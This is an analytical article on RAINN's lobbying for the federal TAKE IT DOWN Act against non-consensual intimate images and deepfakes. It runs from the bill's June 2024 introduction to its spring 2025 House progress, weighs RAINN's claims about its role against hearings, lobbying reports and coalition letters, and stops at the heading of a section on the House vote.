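# RAINN's lobbying for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2024 to 2025

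## RAINN and the law on intimate images before June 2024

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a US federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. It also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, after a year of campaigning by the Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network (RAINN), the country's largest anti-sexual-violence organisation.

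RAINN's claims about its own role have varied in strength. While the bill was still in the House of Representatives, RAINN wrote that it had "led the effort to pass this bill". After the signing, RAINN's *Take It Down Act* described more than a year of shaping the bill's language, advising lawmakers and training advocates. In a later summary of its work, RAINN wrote only that it "helped pass" the law, a claim that is much easier to support than "led".

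### RAINN's services and money

RAINN was founded in 1994 and is best known for the National Sexual Assault Hotline, which people can reach by phone, text or online chat. It works with more than 1,000 local organisations that help survivors. By its own count, RAINN has helped more than 5.5 million people, including 428,000 in its 2025 financial year. It also has a contract with the Department of Defense to run Safe Helpline, a separate service for members of the US military affected by sexual assault.

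The Defense Department contract made up 48% of RAINN's revenue in the year to 31 May 2025 and 39% the year before, according to RAINN's *Audited Financial Statements*. Revenue fell from $27.8 million to $23.9 million, and RAINN spent $26.5 million in the later year. RAINN has a policy department, but its money comes mainly from service contracts. Fees for hotline and consulting services came to $13.3 million, and the Defense Department must account for most of that. Unrestricted contributions added $4.8 million, and federal grants only about $700,000.

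Some of RAINN's other donors and clients are technology companies, which matters because the Act puts duties on online platforms. RAINN lists Google as a corporate partner. Benevity, a workplace-giving service, lists Uber as a RAINN consulting client, and InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, names Google, Lyft and Uber as funders.

The best-documented tie is to Match Group, which owns Tinder and other dating services. Scott Berkowitz, RAINN's founder and president, joined the company's advisory council, according to RAINN's *Feel Secure Online*. Axios' *Match Group moves to protect users from sexual assault* (2018) reported that the company planned to donate "less than six figures" to each organisation affiliated with the council. Match Group later had RAINN review how its apps handled reports of sexual misconduct, starting with Tinder, Hinge and Plenty of Fish, and then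 announced new training and other changes based on the advice. RAINN still offered consulting to online platforms and dating apps after the Act passed, according to its *Prevention & Response Strategies for the Technology Sector* (2025).

The total amount that technology companies pay RAINN has not been established. RAINN's ties to them are a fair reason to scrutinise what it asks of platforms. But here it asked Congress to impose a new legal duty on platforms, which would be odd for an organisation serving those companies' interests, unless the companies had their own reasons for wanting the law.

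### The policy staff and what counts as lobbying

Three people were most important to the campaign. Berkowitz, RAINN's president, spoke for the organization and signed its federal lobbying reports. Stefan Turkheimer, the vice president of public policy, was its main spokesman on the bill and later testified for RAINN at a Senate hearing. The U.S. Senate register of lobbyists lists him as RAINN's contact. Karrie Delaney, the director of federal affairs, lobbied Congress with him.

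US federal law defines "lobbying" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as paid contact with members of Congress, their staff or certain executive officials to influence legislation or policy, plus the work of preparing for that contact. A person counts as a lobbyist after making at least two such contacts and spending at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying. The lawyers Baran and Graham (2025) explain in *Lobbying Disclosure Act ("LDA") Reports Due This Month* that registered organisations must report their federal lobbying, and the related income or expenses, every quarter. The sums are approximate because lobbyists round them to the nearest $10,000 and can leave out small amounts, according to ProPublica, a news organisation that keeps a database of these reports.

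Public advocacy is RAINN's effort to persuade people openly, through press conferences, interviews, articles and appeals to supporters. RAINN does not have to file lobbying reports for this work, even when it influences a senator more than a meeting would, so a record of RAINN's lobbying covers only part of its campaign.

RAINN reported lobbying on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which in 2024 was S. 4569 in the Senate and H.R. 8989 in the House. Both bill numbers appear in RAINN's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which Berkowitz signed on 22 October 2024, and in its *Lobbying Report* (2025), which he signed on 17 January 2025 and which also covers 2024. Beside each number, RAINN wrote that it had communicated with staff and taken part in an "action day" of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a group that campaigns against pornography and sexual exploitation.

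Both reports name the same five lobbyists: Turkheimer, Delaney, Zoey Brewer, Sandi Johnson and Mollie Montague. Virginia lobbying registrations give job titles for three of them. The Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP) page *Rape, Abuse, & Incest National Network* lists Montague as director of state legislative affairs. A later VPAP listing has Johnson as senior legislative policy counsel and Brewer as policy and grassroots coordinator. This small team had to cover the states as well as Congress.

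The entries are weaker evidence than they look, because RAINN carried most of its list over from one report to the next. Both versions still include the EARN IT Act of 2020, a bill on online child abuse that had expired years before. The reports establish that RAINN talked to congressional staff about TAKE IT DOWN at some point in 2024, but not how often or with what effect on the text or the votes.

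It has not been established how much RAINN reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025, or whether its reports for 2025 list the bill under the numbers it received that January, S. 146 and H.R. 633. RAINN's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed more than a year after the bill became law, lists TAKE IT DOWN by name, without a bill number.

A reported sum covers all of an organisation's federal lobbying, so even an exact figure would not show what RAINN spent on this campaign. RAINN's reports for 2024 list dozens of bills and spending requests, on matters from rape kit testing to health centres in Africa. Some of the requests were for RAINN itself. For its Congressional Day of Action, when supporters urge lawmakers to back its priorities, RAINN asked for $3.15 million in the 2025 federal budget for its own hotline.

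According to its audited accounts, RAINN spent $2.46 million on federal and state public policy in the financial year from June 2024 to May 2025, which matches the length of the campaign almost exactly. About $1.42 million of this was for legal work, most of it probably donated by law firms or others, since RAINN also recorded $1.63 million of donated legal services for policy. Policy salaries came to about $614,000. The policy department's spending on the TAKE IT DOWN campaign must have been part of the $2.46 million, though publicity could also have drawn on RAINN's separate communications budget of $3.4 million.

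RAINN's accounts show that it held $5,000 in gifts reserved by donors for public policy at the end of May 2024 and $823,334 a year later. The accounts do not identify the donors or link the money to any bill.

### The law as it stood

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means nude or sexual images of a person shared without that person's consent, whether the images are real or computer-made. The older name, "revenge porn", is misleading because many people who share such images do it for money or amusement, not revenge. A deepfake is a realistic image or video of a real person made or altered with AI, so a sexual deepfake shared without consent is a form of NCII.

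Before the Act, criminal law on intimate images came mostly from the states. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) traces about twelve years of state legislation. By May 2025 every state and the District of Columbia had a law against image-based sexual abuse, according to the Union County Rape Crisis Center's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), but the details varied. New York's law expressly includes digitally created or altered images, but not every state's does, so whether a fake picture was a crime could depend on the state.

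In 2022 Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act, the main federal law on domestic and sexual violence, and gave people depicted in intimate images the right to sue whoever disclosed them without consent. A victim can ask a federal court for money or for an order against the person responsible. This helps if the victim knows who posted the image, can afford a case, and is suing someone who can pay, but it is much less useful against an anonymous account. Suing the website instead is hard because Section 230 of the Communications Act shields online services from many claims over what their users post.

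It was also unclear whether the 2022 right covered AI-made images. The text does not mention them, and the Congressional Research Service treats the question as unsettled. The wording may be broad enough, since it covers a "visual depiction" of an identifiable person, which a fake arguably is. TAKE IT DOWN has not settled the question, because Congress left the 2022 law unchanged. A court could reason that Congress considers "digital forgeries" different from ordinary intimate images, because it named them separately in the new crimes. It could as easily reason that they are a type of intimate image, because the new Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction made by technological means. A deepfake victim who sued in early 2024 would have had to persuade the court that the 2022 law covered deepfakes before getting to the facts.

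Federal law had no general crime of publishing intimate images of adults. Child-exploitation statutes covered sexual images of minors, but when the person pictured was an adult, a federal prosecutor needed another offense that fit the case, such as stalking or extortion.

### How "nudify" apps widened the problem

A "nudify" app uses an image-generating model to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image of them. Early deepfakes required some technical skill and many source images, but an app needs only one photo and a minute or two.

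These apps changed who could be a victim. Most NCII used to start from a real private image that someone had stolen, filmed in secret, or taken with consent and then leaked. People who had never posed for such a picture faced a fairly low risk. The apps put anyone with a photo online at risk, and the culprit can be a classmate or a stranger who never had access to anything private.

It also made it harder to apply laws that legislators had written with leaked photos in mind. Those laws tend to depend on where the image came from, such as whether the person expected it to stay private or whether it shows their actual body. A generated image has no private original, but it can do much the same harm to the person in it because people who see it may well believe it is real.

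RAINN's evidence on the scale of the problem comes from its own hotline, where it reports that messages about online sexual abuse rose between 2020 and 2025. When the Act passed, Berkowitz said he had seen no form of abuse grow so quickly in RAINN's 31 years. Both statements cover technology-enabled abuse in general, so they don't show how much of the growth came from nudify apps rather than leaked photos or blackmail. They also come from an organisation that was arguing for a law. Still, hotline messages are a reasonable early sign of a new kind of abuse.

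### RAINN's earlier work on intimate images

RAINN lobbied on intimate images well before AI became the main concern. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network* lists bills including the SHIELD Act of 2019, the Intimate Imagery and Privacy Protection Act of 2020 and the SHIELD Act of 2022. RAINN also reported lobbying on the 2022 renewal of the Violence Against Women Act, which created the federal right to sue. That renewal covered many subjects, so there is little basis for crediting RAINN with the part on images.

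The SHIELD Act, short for Stopping Harmful Image Exploitation and Limiting Distribution, is the closest predecessor of TAKE IT DOWN. It would have made it a federal crime to distribute someone's private intimate images without consent, filling a gap in federal criminal law for adults. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the 2022 Senate version and another in the next Congress with John Cornyn, a Texas Republican. RAINN also lobbied on the later version, so it had already worked on Klobuchar's legislation when she joined Ted Cruz, the other senator from Texas, on TAKE IT DOWN.

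RAINN had probably started working on deepfakes by the beginning of 2024. Its October 2024 report still listed a "Deep Fakes Bill, not yet introduced" by Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, although Durbin had introduced the DEFIANCE Act that January. The act would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes. In its next report, RAINN replaced the old entry with the bill's name. The entry was most likely left over from before the bill's introduction, when RAINN was already talking to Durbin's office.

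By mid-2024 RAINN had worked on a criminal bill and a bill allowing lawsuits, but neither had become law. Neither would have required platforms to take an image down within a fixed time, which is the first thing many victims want. When Cruz presented the TAKE IT DOWN Act alongside RAINN on 18 June 2024, RAINN's announcement (2024) listed the 48-hour removal rule right after the new crime.

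## From the bill's introduction to its failure in the House, June to December 2024

Two other groups joined Cruz and RAINN at the press conference on 18 June 2024: the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child sexual abuse images, and NCOSE, whose "action day" RAINN mentioned in its lobbying reports. Turkheimer spoke for RAINN. In the remarks RAINN published, he said that "AI-assisted sexual abuse is absolutely abuse" and blamed "the offenders who cause this harm". He later said that he had also told the story of a woman whom Facebook had refused to help, which became central to his case against the platforms. RAINN's release described the new crime as distributing AI-generated images, but the bill also covered real images.

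Delaney gave RAINN's endorsement in *What They’re Saying*, a sheet of supporting statements that the sponsors released with the bill and that Senator Shelley Moore Capito's office published. "Survivors need this bill to address the growing misuse of technology to victimize others," she said. The sheet listed more than 30 endorsers, an unusual mix that included the National Organization for Women, the conservative Family Policy Alliance, police associations, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, IBM, and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies. Somebody must have recruited them before the bill was public. RAINN may have helped, but it hasn't been established who did.

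RAINN's timeline gets several dates from this period wrong. RAINN dates the Senate bill's introduction to April 2024, but the text of S. 4569 is dated 18 June. It puts the House version in June, but Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced it on 10 July, according to The Ripon Advance's *Senate advances Salazar’s TAKE IT DOWN Act to protect revenge porn victims*. RAINN places committee hearings with survivor testimony in September, but the hearing was on 26 June and the committee vote on 31 July. It omits that a senator blocked the bill in September.

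These look like careless mistakes, but the April date matters for one of RAINN's claims. RAINN says it was at the forefront of the fight "for more than a year", but only eleven months passed between the bill's introduction and its signing. The claim is true only if RAINN was working on the bill before it was public, which is plausible, but RAINN has not documented it.

### The Dallas hearing

Cruz, the senior Republican on the Democratic-controlled Commerce Committee, held a field hearing at the University of North Texas at Dallas on 26 June. He was the only senator there, according to the transcript (Senate Commerce Committee, *Take It Down*, 2025). All six witnesses supported the bill. Nobody came from a technology company or a free-speech group, so nobody challenged the testimony. Cruz said he hoped the hearing would "help build momentum".

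Two of the witnesses were 15-year-olds, Elliston Berry of Aledo, Texas, and Francesca Mani of Westfield, New Jersey. Classmates had made fake nude images of both girls in October 2023. A boy ran photos of Berry and her friends through an AI app and spread the results on Snapchat. Her mother, Anna McAdams, testified that Snapchat did not respond to her reports or to a warrant from the sheriff. The images stayed up for eight and a half months, until Cruz's staff called the company. Cruz said the images were gone within an hour of the call. Mani said that one boy at her school got a one-day suspension and the others were not punished.

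The committee also heard from Hollie Toups, a Texan whose private photos had appeared on a website more than a decade earlier, and Andrea Powell, an advocate for survivors of trafficking and sexual exploitation. Turkheimer spoke last.

He began by saying that victims often feel shame, anxiety and depression, sometimes to the point of self-harm or suicide, and can face stigma at work and among friends. He then argued that people usually share intimate pictures on the understanding that they will stay private, so publishing them without consent takes away a person's control over their own body. In his written statement he added that an image made by an app "just underlines the lack of consent". He therefore treated leaked photos and deepfakes as the same wrong, as the bill did.

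Turkheimer's next argument, that a criminal law would deter offenders, was weaker, and he offered no evidence for it. Nearly every state already had a law against NCII, so a federal crime would have to deter people whom state law had not. Deterrence also depends on catching offenders, and Toups testified that she never found out who posted her photos. Turkheimer's argument that making NCII a crime would recognise the harm done to victims was stronger, because that is true however many people the law deters.

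Turkheimer directed most of his anger at the technology companies, which he said would not act unless Congress forced them. He gave the example of a Navy captain who had a brief relationship with a woman and then set up a fake Facebook profile in her name. The captain used it to befriend her friends, new coworkers and softball teammates and send them intimate photos of her. A federal jury convicted him of identity theft. According to Turkheimer, Facebook received 400 requests to remove the photos and refused because it believed the fake profile was more real than the woman.

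Turkheimer gave no names, no date and no source for the 400 requests, and Facebook was not there to answer. If the story is accurate, it illustrates both gaps the bill was meant to fill. The prosecutor relied on identity theft law in a case about intimate photos, and Facebook had no clear federal duty to take them down. McAdams had better evidence about the platforms because Cruz's office was involved in her case. Snapchat removed the images within an hour of a call from his staff, which shows that it was able to do so.

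Near the end of the hearing, Turkheimer said that a *Saturday Night Live* clip uploaded on Sunday morning comes down immediately, while images of sexual abuse spread again and again. He accused the platforms of "prioritizing the rights of NBC Universal" over victims. Cruz then confirmed that the removal rule was modeled on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which platforms take down infringing material when the owner complains. He said that his bill "takes that exact same mechanism".

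Copyright takedowns and removals under the TAKE IT DOWN Act are less alike than the comparison suggests. A platform that ignores a copyright notice risks losing its protection from lawsuits, and a user whose post is removed can contest the removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act instead set a 48-hour deadline, put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in charge of enforcing it, and gave the user no procedure for getting a post restored. The speed that Turkheimer described also owes a lot to software that compares uploads with copies supplied by the studios. Such software can't match a victim's image until somebody submits a copy. Still, the comparison was a good answer to anyone who thought fast removal was impossible.

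Turkheimer also called on the United States to outlaw "the creation and distribution" of these images, and Mani wanted a ban on creating them too. The bill punished only people who published an image or threatened to, so a man who made nude fakes of a colleague and kept them to himself would not have broken it. Turkheimer supported the bill anyway and did not press Cruz on the difference.

### The evidence from RAINN's hotline

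Cruz asked how often RAINN heard about this kind of abuse. Turkheimer replied that he had asked the hotline staff because of the hearing, and they had made him a quick spreadsheet with 36 cases from "the last few shifts". He wasn't sure of the exact period but thought it was about a week or less, and he agreed with Cruz that it was not months.

The count shows that the hotline was regularly hearing about such cases. The rate can't be calculated because Turkheimer did not say how many people contacted the hotline during those shifts, and he had no earlier count to show whether cases were increasing. The 36 cases were a mixture of real images, deepfakes, and deepfakes used to pressure victims into making real images. They were not broken down by type, so the number involving AI could be anywhere from a few to most of them.

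He acknowledged having only "anecdotal data" on how many victims were minors, because the hotline keeps its records anonymous. All 36 reports had come through the online service, which he said is used mainly by people under 18, and he inferred that victims were trending younger. But a sample without phone calls would skew young regardless of the ages of victims overall.

Turkheimer also described four cases from the hotline to show that image abuse overlaps with physical abuse. In his speech, he said one person faced threats to spread photos of a sexual assault from three years earlier, but in his written statement he said the person's rapist was now stalking them online and did not mention photos. He also did not mention images in another case, about a man who groomed a young teenager online.

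The other two cases did involve images. A foster father had filmed himself hurting the victim, and a mother had threatened to share explicit photos if her child revealed that she took money from men for sex with the child. Both cases are good evidence that the two kinds of abuse overlap. They are weaker evidence for a new federal crime, because both victims were probably minors and existing federal law already covered such images of minors.

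Turkheimer's account of sexual extortion was more relevant to the bill. He explained that platforms can automatically recognise abuse images already in a database, so offenders want new ones that the software won't catch. An extortionist poses as a child, sends a fake image of that supposed child, and asks for a real one in return. The extortionist then makes threats, often to get money. The bill would make it a crime to threaten to publish an image, which would apply directly to this kind of extortion and, unlike a removal request, could help before anyone else had seen the picture.

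### RAINN's one-page brief

RAINN also summarized its case for lawmakers in a one-page document, *Pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which is undated but carries the 2024 bill number and Delaney's contact details. It first argues that existing remedies were weak because many states had laws against NCII but enforced them inconsistently, and victims struggled to get images removed or faced costly lawsuits that made them relive the abuse.

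RAINN then made four claims for the bill:

- It would make it a federal crime to publish NCII or threaten to, including realistic computer-made images.
- Platforms would have to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and take reasonable steps to delete duplicates, and the FTC would enforce this.
- People who disclosed an image in good faith, for example to the police or for medical purposes, would have protection.
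- Lawful speech would remain safe, because the crime covered only knowing publication and a fake had to look realistic to a "reasonable person".

The last claim needed more argument. The requirement that a person publish "knowingly" limits whom a prosecutor can charge. It does not protect users when a company with 48 hours to decide removes a lawful picture rather than risk a fine, and RAINN's brief offers no solution to that problem.

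The sponsors made the same four points in almost the same words in a December press release from the Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI ‘Revenge Porn’*. They too called the bill narrow and relied on the "reasonable person" test to show that it respected the First Amendment. RAINN most likely adapted a summary from the sponsors, though the borrowing could have gone the other way. Taking the sponsors' message to other offices is useful lobbying, but it isn't evidence that RAINN changed the bill.

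### The July letter and the committee vote

The best evidence that RAINN led any part of the 2024 campaign is a 26 July letter to Senate leaders, which RAINN "spearheaded" according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Broad Coalition Urges Swift Passage of Sen. Cruz's TAKE IT DOWN Act*. About two dozen others signed, including the National Organization for Women, Porn Free Colorado, the dating app Bumble, and the mothers of Berry and Mani. The signers stressed that no federal law required platforms to remove intimate images on request. Cruz's staff had reason to credit an ally generously, but they did not describe any other group's work this way.

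LegiScan's *US SB4569* records that the committee approved the bill on 31 July with a substitute amendment, which replaces a bill's whole text. The vote was unanimous. By then more than 60 organisations had endorsed the bill, including Microsoft, Meta, TikTok and Match Group.

The companies' support doesn't fit well with Turkheimer's picture of companies that had to be forced, but it doesn't refute it. A company may support a rule because it already does most of what the rule requires, or because it wants its competitors to have the same costs. Meta pointed to its work on StopNCII.org and Take It Down, two services that help people stop their images from spreading. TikTok wanted "a uniform federal standard". Internet Works, a coalition of small and medium-sized platforms, said it had worked with the committee's staff and that the substitute would make compliance easier for such companies.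 Its influence on the text at this stage is better documented than RAINN's.

The sponsors later added Google, the US Chamber of Commerce and the conservative group Heritage Action to their list of supporters in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What They're Saying*. It is not known whether RAINN used its ties to Google and Match Group to seek their support.

### Booker's objection

Cruz tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 25 September. Under this procedure the Senate passes a bill without a recorded vote, but a single senator can stop it. Cruz said that 99 senators had no objection. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat and Mani's own senator, objected without giving a reason, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024). Cruz then asked to pass the bill with seven other bills. Booker objected again, this time saying that laws against online abuse should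 not have "unintended criminal consequences".

*Booker scuffles with Ted Cruz after blocking deepfake porn bill in Senate* (Fox, 2024) reported that Booker thought the definitions of "deepfake" and "harm" were too broad and could lead to prosecutions that Congress did not intend. Cruz replied that he had copied the language Booker himself negotiated for the SHIELD Act, Klobuchar's earlier bill, which the Senate had passed that summer. This is a fair reply to the concern about "harm" but not to the one about "deepfake", because Cruz said in the same speech that the Senate had not yet dealt with publishing deepfakes.

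The election was also less than six weeks away. Booker was supporting Colin Allred, Cruz's opponent in Texas, and The Hill's *Cruz gets heated after Booker blocks deepfake revenge porn bill* (2024) presented the clash as a sign that Democrats did not want to give Cruz a victory before the election. Booker's spokesperson accused Cruz of staging a stunt for his campaign. Both accusations are believable. The two senators reached a deal after the election, but they also changed the bill.

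Cruz's staff published statements by Mani and Berry, but none by RAINN, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’ Blocked*. Mani said that Booker had "failed me and my fellow victims". RAINN does not seem to have commented publicly on the episode, and whether it lobbied Booker in private is unknown.

By 27 November Booker had become a co-sponsor. According to *Booker signs onto amended anti-deepfake bill he previously blocked* (Fox, 2024), the new draft covered more types of website and required platforms to do more to tell users about their rights. Both changes are in the version that the Senate passed in December (Congressional Record, 2024). The June bill applied to services that mainly host users' own posts. The December version also applied to any site that publishes or hosts NCII as a regular part of its business,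 which included "revenge porn" sites that choose their own material. It also required platforms to explain the removal process in plain language.

Both changes broadened a bill that Booker had called too broad. But the sponsors narrowed the definition of a fake by replacing "deepfake" with "digital forgery", meaning a computer-made or altered intimate image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The June version had required only that a reasonable person would believe the image showed the individual.

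They also created a separate offence for digital forgeries. Under the June text, a prosecutor in a case involving images of adults would have had to show that someone obtained or created the image in circumstances where the person depicted could expect privacy, a test that suits leaked photos better than fakes. For forgeries, the December version replaced this test with one based on whether the person had consented to publication.

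It is unclear how much of this was Booker's doing, because the committee had already approved a replacement text in July. He seems to have won no changes to the wording on "harm", which was the same in December as in June.

### Senate passage and failure in the House

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 3 December. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, did not object, but he entered two concerns in the Congressional Record. He feared companies that offer end-to-end encryption would have to weaken it to find and delete images, because they cannot read their users' messages. He also thought people could misuse removal requests to get lawful speech taken down. Wyden called these "solvable issues" and regretted that the sponsors had not solved them.

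The bill reached the House with only weeks left in the session. Its last recorded action, on 4 December, was "Held at the desk", according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, meaning the House had received the bill but had not sent it to a committee.

The next day RAINN and 33 other organisations wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, asking them to pass both TAKE IT DOWN and the DEFIANCE Act, which would let deepfake victims sue. AI policy groups were prominent in the effort. Encode (2024) published the letter and headed the list of signatories, and Americans for Responsible Innovation publicised it in MacKenzie's *Coalition Pushes Congress to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes*. RAINN was listed alphabetically among the other signatories.

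The signatories cited better numbers than Turkheimer had in Dallas. In polling by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 15% of children knew of someone at their school who had made or been a victim of AI-generated NCII in the past year. This still isn't a count of victims, since many children at one school may know of the same case, but it suggests that the experiences of Berry and Mani were not rare.

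House leaders then included TAKE IT DOWN in a year-end government funding package. The package collapsed in a partisan fight over its wider contents, and Congress passed a smaller one without the bill. RAINN does not appear to have made a public statement about this at the time. S. 4569 expired with the 118th Congress at the start of January 2025, so Cruz and Klobuchar had to reintroduce the bill and get it through the Senate again.

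## From reintroduction to the President's signature, January to May 2025

Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced the bill on 16 January 2025. Republicans had won control of the Senate, so Cruz now chaired the Commerce Committee and could set its agenda. Booker, who had blocked the bill in September, was one of its 17 co-sponsors. Salazar introduced the House version on 22 January.

The sponsors again credited RAINN with a letter. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz, Klobuchar, Reps. Salazar, Dean Continue Fight*, RAINN "spearheaded a letter with 23 additional groups". This was probably the July 2024 letter, which had about the same number of signatories and which the committee had described in the same way. If so, it isn't evidence that RAINN did anything new in January.

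The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 13 February, four weeks after its reintroduction. Passage had taken more than five months in 2024. In *Senate Passes TAKE IT DOWN Act*, MacKenzie quoted Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), as saying that Congress had come "an inch from the goal line" the year before. ARI and Encode, the AI policy group behind the December letter, had collected more than 7,500 petitions for the bill and the DEFIANCE Act.

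The House was harder to predict. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had opposed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2024, according to Privacy Daily's *House Passes Take It Down Act on Near-Unanimous Vote Despite Privacy Concerns* (2025). KOSA would have required platforms to add safeguards for children. House leaders were not against TAKE IT DOWN, since they had put it in their failed December funding package, but the sponsors needed them to make it a priority.

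### The March roundtable

On 3 March, Cruz, Salazar and First Lady Melania Trump hosted a roundtable on the bill in the Capitol. Her speech there was her first in public since returning to the White House, according to Goodin (2025), in *First Lady Pool Reports of March 3, 2025*. Johnson and Scalise attended, as did Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had to approve the bill. Ro Khanna of California was the only Democratic lawmaker there, and the First Lady said she had expected to see more Democratic leaders.

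Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, the two teenagers who had testified in Dallas, told their stories again. Breeze Liu, another victim of deepfake pornography, had founded a company that makes software for finding and removing such images. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina state legislator, had lost his son to suicide after an online extortionist threatened the boy. Guffey said that even with his position he could only occasionally get victims' images taken down. Cruz said of Berry's case that it "should not take a sitting senator" to get a picture removed.

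According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House Leaders Pledge to Advance ‘Take It Down’ Act*, Turkheimer said that children who contact RAINN's hotline suffer much the same harm as victims of in-person abuse, except that "it keeps happening over and over and over again" whenever the image resurfaces. RAINN (2025) wrote that he also discussed an increase in hotline visitors reporting this kind of abuse. The published accounts of his remarks contain no figures, so the only support for the increase is RAINN's own statement.

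He also promised too much. "In forty-eight hours, this is done," he said, according to The Spectator's *Melania Trump takes on revenge porn and deepfakes*, and he told victims they would not have to be "retraumatized". The 48 hours start only when a platform receives a valid request. A victim whose picture is on ten sites may have to make ten requests, and somebody can post it on an eleventh the next day. The bill would give victims a deadline they could hold a platform to, a big improvement on being ignored, but it could not guarantee that an image would stay offline.

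In response, Johnson called himself "a full supporter", and Scalise said that bringing the bill to the House floor quickly would be a priority. The following evening, Berry was the First Lady's guest at President Trump's address to Congress, in which he said he looked forward to signing the bill.

### RAINN's disputed "testimony"

RAINN's April press release correctly used the term "panel discussion" for an event that RAINN's later timeline calls "a hearing". The timeline places the event before the House committee's approval and says it included support from the First Lady and House leaders, "as well as testimony from RAINN".

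The House did hold a hearing, on 26 March, but RAINN did not testify. The witnesses listed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2025) were:

- Dawn Hawkins of NCOSE
- Yiota Souras of NCMEC
- Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute
- Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a former FTC commissioner invited by the Democrats

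The First Lady was not a witness either. In its report on the bill, the House committee listed this as the only related hearing.

The hearing in RAINN's timeline therefore seems to have been the roundtable. The word "hearing" may have been a careless choice, but it makes RAINN's role sound more formal than it was. Lawmakers from both parties can question a witness at a hearing, whereas Turkheimer was speaking at an event that the bill's supporters had organised to promote it. His only documented testimony to Congress on the bill was at the Dallas hearing in June 2024.

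### The committee vote and RAINN's Day of Action

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 49 to 1 on 8 April. Democrats offered five amendments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight* (2025). Their main complaint was that the FTC would have to enforce the law just after Trump had dismissed two of its commissioners, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Darren Soto of Florida proposed delaying the law until they were reinstated.

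Kathy Castor, also a Florida Democrat, tried to attach KOSA to the bill and lost 20 to 31. Gus Bilirakis, a Republican who had introduced KOSA with her, voted against the amendment because he thought it would "kill" TAKE IT DOWN, as Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) reported. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, cast the only vote against the bill, after criticising the FTC dismissals and the administration in general. The committee made no changes to the text.

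RAINN held its Congressional Day of Action on the same day. It later wrote that it had brought 32 survivor advocates to Congress. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *Survivor-Led Advocacy at the Congressional Day of Action* (2025) instead lists 21 survivor advocates and 12 hotline volunteers, who met a total of 42 senators and representatives. RAINN also distinguished the two groups in its statement that day, explaining that the volunteers were there to speak for children they had helped. RAINN's figure of 32 probably includes the volunteers, since the two groups total 33, though some of the volunteers may be survivors too.

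The Day of Action also covered bills other than TAKE IT DOWN. One participant, the podcast host Shenea Stiletto, planned to lobby for at least four bills, including the SHIELD and DEFIANCE Acts, according to the Circuspreneur Podcast's *Congressional Day of Action with RAINN*. The event probably did not change the committee's decision on TAKE IT DOWN, which came the same day and was nearly unanimous. Scalise had promised five weeks earlier to move the bill quickly. The meetings may have firmed up support before the floor vote, but little opposition remained.

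RAINN also says it "championed survivors who testified". It has not named them or described the help, perhaps to protect their privacy. The two best-known survivors had other ways to reach Congress. Berry's mother had called Cruz's office herself, and Berry said in April that she had worked with that office "to write the TAKE IT DOWN Act". The White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Celebrates Committee Passage of Take It Down Act* (2025) includes her statement and comments from other survivors, parents and advocates, but none from RAINN.

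### A coalition of more than 120 organisations

RAINN signed a letter to Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, on 25 March. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Coalition Letter* (2025) lists RAINN third, after Encode and ARI. The Sexual Violence Prevention Association is fourth, and the remaining names are in alphabetical order. RAINN was in the alphabetical part of the December letter, so its higher place suggests that it helped organise this one.

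NCMEC led the largest letter, which went to House leaders on 9 April. More than 185 organisations joined it, along with survivors and their families, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. Meta, Google, Amazon and X sent a separate letter with several trade groups and Hive, an AI company. They wrote that the bill would "better equip tech companies to take action" against people who make non-consensual deepfakes.

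The sponsors counted more than 30 supporters in June 2024, more than 100 by January 2025 and more than 120 by April. Meta, TikTok and Google had endorsed the bill in 2024. Snap, which owns the app where Berry's pictures had stayed up for months, had endorsed it by January, and X and Amazon had done so by the House vote. Two large technology trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, took no public position.

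Sen. Ted Cruz's staff did much of the recruiting of supporters for the bill. They rallied public interest groups and helped persuade companies to support it, according to a TIME article included in *WTAS*, a collection of press coverage from Cruz's office. In the article, Sunny Gandhi of Encode said that Cruz had put "an unbelievable amount of muscle" into the bill and that his staff had worked hard to stop companies opposing it. Cruz's office naturally chose flattering extracts, but Encode could have claimed more of the credit for itself.

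### The House vote and its two opponents

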